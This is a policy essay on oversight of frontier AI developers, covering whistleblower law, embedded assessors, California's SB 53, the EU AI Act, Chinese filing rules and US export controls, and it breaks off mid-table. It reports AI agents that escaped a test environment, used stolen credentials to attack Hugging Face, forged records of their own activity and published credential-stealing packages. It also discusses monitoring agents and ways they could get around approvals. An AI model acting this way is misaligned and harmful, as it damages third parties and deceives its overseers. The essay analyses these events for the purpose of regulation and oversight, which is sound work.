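Nobody has to pass an examination to train an AI model. The closest American precedent is a professional examination for software engineers, which the national council of engineering licensing boards introduced in 2013. Hardly any employer or law required the licence, so only 81 people had taken the examination by the time the council dropped it for lack of interest in 2019.

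A compulsory examination would attract more candidates, but it is unclear what it should test. Engineers broadly agree on how to handle credentials, when to halt a run and whom to tell about an incident, but not on how to make a powerful model safe. For now, a short compulsory course on what they agree on, like the one British animal researchers take, seems more useful than a certificate of competence in AI safety.

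Making one senior person answerable for the company's compliance is easier. Anthropic has a "responsible scaling officer" who oversees its safety framework, but the company created the post and could abolish it. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest requiring companies to have a chief risk officer, which would make such a role permanent. British banking law goes further. Since 2016 regulators have had to approve a bank's senior managers, each of whom has written responsibilities and can be fined personally. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter of complaint, whereas a fine on the bank alone would have cost him very little.

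### Reporting, and protection for people who report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The duty falls on the company, so an engineer who sees an incident has no obligation to tell the government. American aviation offers a way to encourage individual reports. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty.

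The California law also bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out many of the engineers who might see an incident first. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The EU extends its general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of its AI law, and its AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025.

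Existing American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report something illegal, which is weak protection in AI, where a company can take a serious risk without breaking any rule. A bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would also protect people who report AI security weaknesses and dangers to public safety. *Certified Safe* recommends that Congress strengthen federal whistleblower protection before any system of AI approvals begins. It also recommends that the regulator vet its own staff, because they would know the secrets of every company they supervised.

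Companies can discourage staff from reporting concerns without dismissing anyone. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. Access to experts matters because an official may need months to work out whether a complaint about a training run is serious.

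### Foreign staff

American export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". If a company shares controlled plans for making advanced chips with a Chinese engineer on a temporary visa, it may need the same licence as if it had sent the plans to China. The rule does not apply to American citizens, permanent residents or refugees, or to published information.

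In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have put the weights of the most powerful unpublished models under export control. That May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Chip designers are therefore more familiar with export controls than most AI researchers are. If the government controlled training methods as it controls chip designs, an AI company might need a licence before some of its own staff could read a colleague's notes on those methods.

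This could exclude many AI researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that, of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those from China have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the deemed export rule would not affect them. A clearance requirement would be harsher, because the government normally grants clearances only to citizens.

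Employers also have to avoid illegal discrimination. In 2023 General Motors paid a $365,000 penalty after the Justice Department found that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on non-citizen workers. Nationality is a crude guide to loyalty. Screening by nationality would have flagged Ding, along with thousands of innocent colleagues, and it would miss a citizen who sold secrets to pay a debt.

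Suspicion can drive researchers away even when the law lets them stay. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities after a federal campaign against Chinese espionage. About 42% were afraid to conduct research, and 61% had felt pressure to leave the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. Still, a researcher who leaves takes far more knowledge abroad than most spies could steal. Checking the few people who can copy a model's weights, and giving them a right of appeal, would do less damage than a ban based on nationality.

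### Outsiders inside the company

An embedded assessor is an outsider who works alongside a company's staff with access close to theirs, whereas personnel rules usually keep outsiders away from dangerous work. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies also pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement.

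Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. An assessor can read the secret material and tell the public what it implies. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment, desks and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it decides which passages fall into them.

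That power mattered almost at once. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the study, METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

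Under earlier terms, Anthropic had the right to veto a METR review altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed this right and reported that Anthropic had made no redactions. But they had worked only from the company's internal risk report. Assessors later had access to much more information, which increased the amount Anthropic could remove.

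Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and they have some reason to, because METR has published a conclusion that an assessor afraid of losing access might have left out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

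OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it calls pilot assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
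|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is to follow |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks, with no payment beyond computing, equipment and workspace |
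| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant each request to see more. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Its unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. Transluce may tell the public which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

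Conversations with staff are more tightly controlled. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Even after an approved conversation, Apollo cannot publish what it learned unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said assessors could ask to speak to other staff.

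Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. Finding faults for OpenAI's engineers may still improve safety more than another public report would, but it should not count as independent oversight.

Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. The contrast with nuclear inspectors is even clearer, because federal regulations have long required American plants to give resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular employees and forbidden plants to warn staff that an inspector is coming. AI assessors have one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Anthropic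 aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded assessors, including their funding, access and independence.

Better access would still leave the problem of what to audit. Ajeya Cotra, who studies catastrophic risks from AI, doubts that there is enough yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies rarely make precise safety claims that an outsider could check, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She would like companies to publish more evidence so that a wider group of researchers could develop such methods. Her argument is a good reason not to treat an assessor's approval as a safety certificate, but a weaker reason to delay embedding assessors, because they may discover which evidence is worth publishing.

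OpenAI also wants time to correct faults before the public hears of them, a principle it set out in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company ignored its own safety framework, because publicity may be needed to get that problem fixed.

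### The OpenAI dismissals

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) had relayed reports that some material might have reached an outside safety organisation. A week later OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

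The researchers give a different account. In July, OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

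OpenAI has not said publicly what information they shared or which policy they broke, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. A company needs rules on confidential material and cannot let each employee decide alone which details are harmless. But OpenAI had made a similar accusation before, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. He said this was a safety document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for sensitive details. OpenAI disputed parts of his account.

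Whoever is right, an employee who knows only that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders will probably say less to the next assessor. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had already discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI's list of approved employees could help if the people on it have clear permission to speak, but it doesn't help someone outside the list who has seen a problem that the approved staff missed.

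California's law may not protect such a conversation either. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. A private evaluator such as METR is none of these. Legislators could add accredited assessors to the list and guarantee private interviews. Companies could still punish employees who passed on secrets unrelated to safety.

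Ongoing reliability checks could make the problem worse. Security staff look for resentment, secrecy and unusual contact with outsiders, and an employee preparing to report a danger may show all three. If the employer runs the checks and decides who fails, it can remove a critic and call the decision a security matter. American laboratories with Tier 1 pathogens assess their own staff. An AI law could instead let people who fail appeal to the regulator, as Canadian scientists can when the government refuses them a clearance.

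### When AI agents do the research

All these rules assume that people do the research, but AI agents now do some of it, and rules about people control less of the research as agents do more. NPR reports that Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development significantly, and that METR's November study of the company raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own.

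Handing even routine work to AI agents can remove a person who would have reported a problem. In the invented AI company whose model learned to break into networks in August, an engineer watching the run might have noticed something odd and told a colleague, an assessor or the state. If an agent watches the run instead, there may be no human witness to protect, and whistleblower laws would lose some of their value even if every company obeyed them.

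Vetting the researcher who starts an agent does not show what the agent will do. The equivalent of a background check for an AI system is testing it before the company gives it access to important systems, and the equivalent of a reliability programme is monitoring it constantly. Apollo will do something similar at OpenAI when it examines whether models have tried to undermine their developers' controls during internal use. The European code already treats a model that might copy itself or sabotage a system as an insider threat, alongside disloyal employees.

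Two-person approval rules must also be rewritten to require two humans, because two agents built on the same model may share the same fault. A password is not enough proof that a human approved something, as the stolen credentials in the Hugging Face break-in showed. A physical key that someone has to touch would be harder for an agent to get around. But a researcher whose agents request approval 300 times a day will soon stop reading the requests, so companies would have to reserve two-person approval for a few actions, such as copying weights or disabling a monitor.

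Agents are easier for a regulator to oversee than human staff in one way, because a company can record every command they run and, for many models, the written reasoning behind it. Transluce will read some of these records at OpenAI, but OpenAI chooses which. A law could require developers to keep these records for several years and let assessors choose which ones to sample.

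## Which rules on AI developers' procedures are already in force?

Most procedures that frontier developers follow began as company policy. California and the European Union now require the largest developers to write such policies and follow them, but neither requires them to get permission before training a model. China has something closer to a licence, mainly for AI services offered to the public.

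### Anthropic's borrowed levels

American laboratories match their precautions to the organism they handle. Harmless microbes require little more than a clean bench and hand-washing, while Ebola virus requires airtight suits or sealed cabinets. In September 2023 Anthropic borrowed this scheme for its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted AI models into levels by how much harm they could do.

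| Level | Laboratory biosafety | Anthropic's levels in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill | Models with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Microbes that cause moderate disease | Models with early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable to help an attacker much |
| 3 | Microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled | Models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act on their own to a limited degree |
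| 4 | Microbes that often kill and may have no treatment | Not yet defined |

Each of Anthropic's safety levels came with security measures and limits on use. The company tested its models during training and promised to pause if they became too capable for its safeguards. In May 2025 it applied level 3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a weapon of mass destruction.

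A scheme like this commits a company to precautions before it has a finished product and a reason to play down the danger. But biologists usually know an organism's level from long experience, whereas Anthropic had to make a model before it could measure what the model could do. And while a level 4 laboratory keeps its viruses inside, Anthropic sold its level 3 model to the public, so much of the containment consisted of software that blocked dangerous requests.

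The comparison with laboratories is weakest on who makes the rules. Laboratories follow a federal manual, whereas Anthropic wrote its own levels, judged its own models and could change the policy at any time. Eight days before it applied level 3, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer required protection against some insiders.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause development unilaterally. Its new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and many of the strictest safeguards are now recommendations. Anthropic still commits to publishing regular risk reports. It would also delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors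 carried on.

A promise that lapses when rivals are moving fast protects people least when they most need it, though Kaplan may be right that a lone pause would mostly hand the lead to less careful companies. That is also a good argument for regulation, since a law can make every competitor in a country stop at the same time. OpenAI's framework has an exception similar to Anthropic's. Since April 2025 it has allowed the company to relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

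### What California requires

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

The law covers developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any used to refine the model later. Its main duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it:

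- decides whether a model's abilities could contribute to a catastrophe, and what safeguards to apply;
- reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company;
- uses outside testers;
- protects unreleased weights from theft;
- manages the danger that a model in internal use will get around the company's controls.

A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

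SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework, and the state can seek a fine if it does not. The law therefore regulates the work to some extent, because a company that promises to test a model before its staff use it now has a legal duty to do so. But the law sets no minimum standard of safety, so a company could comply with a framework that tolerates a good deal of risk. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and nothing in the law prevented this.

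Most of the other duties concern disclosure. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outside testers took part. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use. Officials can therefore learn about a model that no customer has seen. But a developer that examines its internal models less thoroughly has less to report, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* and its companion piece on California point out.

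The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but the fines apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that hid an incident would break the law without risking a fine under it.

The bill was stricter before it passed. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments lowered the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version would also have required annual independent audits from 2030.

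### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but developers do not have to comply with either until 2027 at the earliest.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
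| Additional oversight | None | A state oversight office | An annual independent audit |

New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of its RAISE Act in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) still saw that year's state bills as moving from liability towards transparency, after the controversy over SB 1047, a bill California's governor vetoed in 2024. New York then removed the ban and brought its law closer to California's. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, consider this convergence more important than the remaining differences. It at least lets a company use much the same framework in both states.

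Illinois is the first state to require outside audits, according to a summary by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) for the law firm Skadden. The auditor checks whether a large developer complies with the law. An audit could catch a company that promised tests and never ran them, but it might miss one whose tests were as faulty as Dugway's method for killing anthrax.

Large developers in Illinois must also register, which is different from needing a licence. According to the local radio station Rewind 93.5, they must file a statement with their contacts and places of business, and pay fees towards the cost of running the scheme.

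The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey on the three laws, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed rules. The Carnegie Endowment's report on California, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes a similar arrangement. Companies know most about the technology, so they design the precautions and publish evidence about them, and the government checks their claims. This evidence should help legislators write better rules.

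So far California has relied more on trusting AI developers than on checking what they do. It has no routine inspections or compulsory audits, and SB 53 does not let the Office of Emergency Services order an investigation after an incident. Ziosi and her co-writers accept that the state needs stronger evaluation of models and fuller reports of serious incidents. They also want it to prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

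### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days in July 2026. OpenAI may have had no duty to tell California about the attack.

SB 53 requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Nobody is known to have been physically hurt in the Hugging Face attack.

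The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and some of the agents forged records of their own activity. But deception counts only if it demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the Institute for Law & AI doubts that a developer can judge this with confidence. The duty might not apply at all if OpenAI used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train the model mainly responsible, and public information does not show whether it did.

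Laboratories with select agents must report releases even if nobody falls ill, and the Institute for Law & AI proposes a similar rule for AI. Developers would have to report any autonomous cyberattack, any theft of unreleased weights and any case in which a model got around its controls, whether or not harm followed, as well as near misses. Officials could demand records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts and warn other developers whose systems had the same weakness.

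These changes would do more for safety than a larger fine, since the state can't penalise or learn from an incident it doesn't know about. Executive Order N-9-26 has already directed state agencies to recommend a wider definition of reportable incidents. The public does not yet know how many reports California has received. The first annual summary is due from January 2027, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

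### Enforcement in California

California does not appear to have fined any developer under SB 53. In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that, given this rating, OpenAI's own framework required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026).

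An outsider can't easily settle such a dispute, because the company wrote the rule and can argue about what it meant. Developers are harder to prosecute when their commitments are vague, so a law that enforces only a company's own promises may encourage companies to write vague ones.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack, subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, and sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption. These laws apply to businesses generally, and Bonta can use them without proving that an incident met SB 53's definition.

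The complaint concerns OpenAI's procedures as well as its public statements. Bonta alleges that the company removed protections from experimental models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. The state claims that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and wants a court to order the company to stop such risky activities (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

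If the state wins, a court could impose conditions on OpenAI's testing that SB 53 does not. But those conditions would bind only OpenAI, and only after the damage was done. A lawsuit is also a slower way to get information than a select agent inspection, where the inspector can copy records on the spot. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta complains OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

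### The European Union

The EU AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is larger. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, far more than California can impose for a single violation.

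A code of practice, which the Commission approved in 2025, describes one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta declined but must still comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter regulates daily work in more detail than SB 53 does.

A signatory must decide who in the company oversees systemic risk, who manages each particular risk and who checks that these arrangements work, and give those people enough money, staff and authority. It must consider four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, it sets in advance the level of risk it will accept. It then evaluates the model at planned points during development and again before release, and must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. It must normally send a detailed safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission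 that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the market.

The code also sets deadlines for a first report of an incident. A company has two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

The legal duty behind these deadlines is less certain. Legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for finished AI systems, such as medical devices, and later applied it to general-purpose models without adapting it. The definition covers serious harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. If so, the Hugging Face attack would not count. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches, but neither the guidelines nor the code can bind a court.

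OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. It did not report an incident two months earlier, in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The Institute for Law & AI thinks uncertainty about the law may partly explain the omission. A company that fears a fine of 3% of its turnover has good reason to interpret an unclear duty narrowly, so it would be sensible to reward companies that report everything, as aviation regulators do for pilots.

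The Act is also harder to apply to internal models, because it mainly covers models on the EU market. OpenAI says it never intended to release the model that played the largest part in the Hugging Face attack. A second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale during the incident, which makes it easier to argue that the Act applied. An attack carried out entirely by unreleased models might fall outside the Act.

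The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, but it does not license models. It does not appear to have fined a frontier developer yet. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the three American state laws together are moving the United States towards a system comparable to the EU's. This is true of the paperwork they require, but none of them lets a state official order a model off the market.

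### Ethics committees and filing in China

In China, some AI research needs approval from an ethics committee before it can begin. Since December 2023, universities, research institutes and companies have had to set up such a committee if their work in fields such as medicine, biology or AI raises sensitive ethical questions. The committee needs at least seven members, including people with expertise in ethics and law and people from outside the institution. It can approve a project, ask for changes or refuse it, and normally reviews approved work at least once a year.

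Some projects also need a second review by outside experts, arranged by a government authority. These include algorithms that could mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at stake. The second review may be unnecessary if another government approval already covers the ethical questions.

This rule governs the work, but the committee that can refuse approval usually belongs to the institution that wants to do the research. The system is therefore closer to review by an American biosafety committee than to a British project licence. It is unclear how often the committees examine the training of large models, or whether one has ever stopped a training run. Their criteria are broad, including fairness, privacy and controllable risk, with no fixed test for skills such as hacking. In August 2025 the industry ministry proposed more detailed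 ethics rules specifically for AI.

The Chinese government controls AI services offered to the public more tightly. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, officials review the filing and test the model, and the company cannot lawfully launch the service until they accept the filing. By the end of 2024, they had accepted 302 services.

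The technical standard behind these reviews covers some of the development process. A developer must sample its training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. It must also keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those in a test. Many of the questions concern politics, because the first category of forbidden content is anything that violates "core socialist values". A model could pass this test even if it were very good at breaking into computers.

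China enforces the filing rule. A campaign that began in April 2025 targeted services that had not filed, among others, and in its first stage the Cyberspace Administration acted against more than 3,500 AI products for various violations. But the rule exempts companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so it would not apply to a powerful model that a company kept for its own research.

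### Could anyone have stopped the August training run?

The fictional AI company's model learned to break into networks in August, a month into training, but the company did not notice until October. Suppose the company is large enough for all these rules to apply.

Under California's SB 53, the company would have to follow its own framework before using the model extensively inside the company in November. Officials might learn of the hacking skill from a quarterly summary around the end of the year. They could seek a fine if the company had ignored its framework, but they could not use SB 53 to forbid the model's use.

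If the company planned to sell the model in Europe, the AI Office would hear about the model much earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which it can usually work out before training begins. If the company had signed the code, it would also have scheduled tests during the training run, and one of these might reveal the skill in August. The company itself would then have to decide whether the risk was acceptable. The AI Office's power to intervene would be clearest after February, once the model was on sale.

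A Chinese ethics committee could have refused the project before July, but it would have had to foresee a skill that the developers did not expect. The Cyberspace Administration could block the public launch in February, though probably not because of the hacking. None of these rules clearly lets an official who learned of the skill in August halt the training.

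## Is the United States beginning to license frontier AI?

Federal officials have begun to review some frontier models before release, and OpenAI has held back a launch at their request. No statute requires companies to ask for permission, so this is not yet legally a licensing system. The reviews also focus on release, after much of the dangerous work is done. Three proposals in Congress would give officials stronger powers, and one would let the government slow the research itself.

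### A voluntary review with unpublished rules

For months the Trump administration dismissed concerns about AI and national security, and dealt with AI safety laws mainly by trying to override state ones. According to Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, the administration's position changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking skills.

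In the first week of June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day government review. In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called the order an important step but wanted Congress to write a law as well.

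The administration has a framework for AI models but had not published it by 13 October, when the legal website Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026). Conner's open questions include which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, and a ban on sharing would remove that second check.

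It is also hard to tell who makes the decisions. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), sent in August, a group of senators asked the administration which agencies and officials were responsible for judging a model's risk and deciding on its development, release or export. The letter names several candidates, including the Department of Commerce, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA. A small company would have had little chance of finding out who was responsible when even senators had to ask.

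Since the review is voluntary, a company that declines it should not be breaking any rule. But the government can pressure developers in other ways, and it did so within days of the order.

### Export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Such controls normally require a company to get a licence before it sends the technology abroad or, under the deemed export rule, shares it with certain foreign nationals inside the United States. This makes them the closest thing to a federal licensing requirement that has been applied to a frontier model. However, they only restrict who may have a model and don't prevent a company from building one.

 

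Six days later two House Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two House Republicans, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026) reports that they asked for the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and review process. They also asked how much evidence the department had required and how it would apply the same standards in future, and gave it until 26 June to reply. In August the senators were still asking whether the administration would use export controls to restrict foreign nationals inside the country. Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public in November, so the controls did not keep the company out of the market permanently.

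OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 that summer, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview for a small group of partners and told the government who was taking part. Sam Altman called this "bad news" on social media. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI must have noticed how the government had treated Anthropic, both in June and in an earlier dispute over AI services for classified systems. This is an inference about OpenAI's motives, but a plausible one, because seeing how a competitor was treated could have put pressure on OpenAI without any direct threat.

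Even a perfect check on a model's public release cannot prevent harm the model does during testing. In the same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, and GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved.

### Auditors by 31 December

The White House's task force on advanced AI, the SI Force ("Super Intelligence Force"), has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

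Congress has passed no law that requires frontier developers to have such auditors, so the deadline probably depends on the companies' cooperation, as does the voluntary accord that Anthropic and OpenAI have already joined. Those two may have the least to do because they already host outside assessors. Other developers would find it much easier to meet a deadline for hiring an auditor than one for passing an audit. A developer could sign a contract on December 31 and still be negotiating three months later over what the auditor may see.

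The deadline's value will depend on who qualifies as an auditor, who reads the findings, and what officials do when a finding is bad. Illinois has at least put its audit requirement into law, and its compulsory audits begin in 2028.

### Three proposals in Congress

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on who would do the testing and whether a company must wait for approval.

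| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
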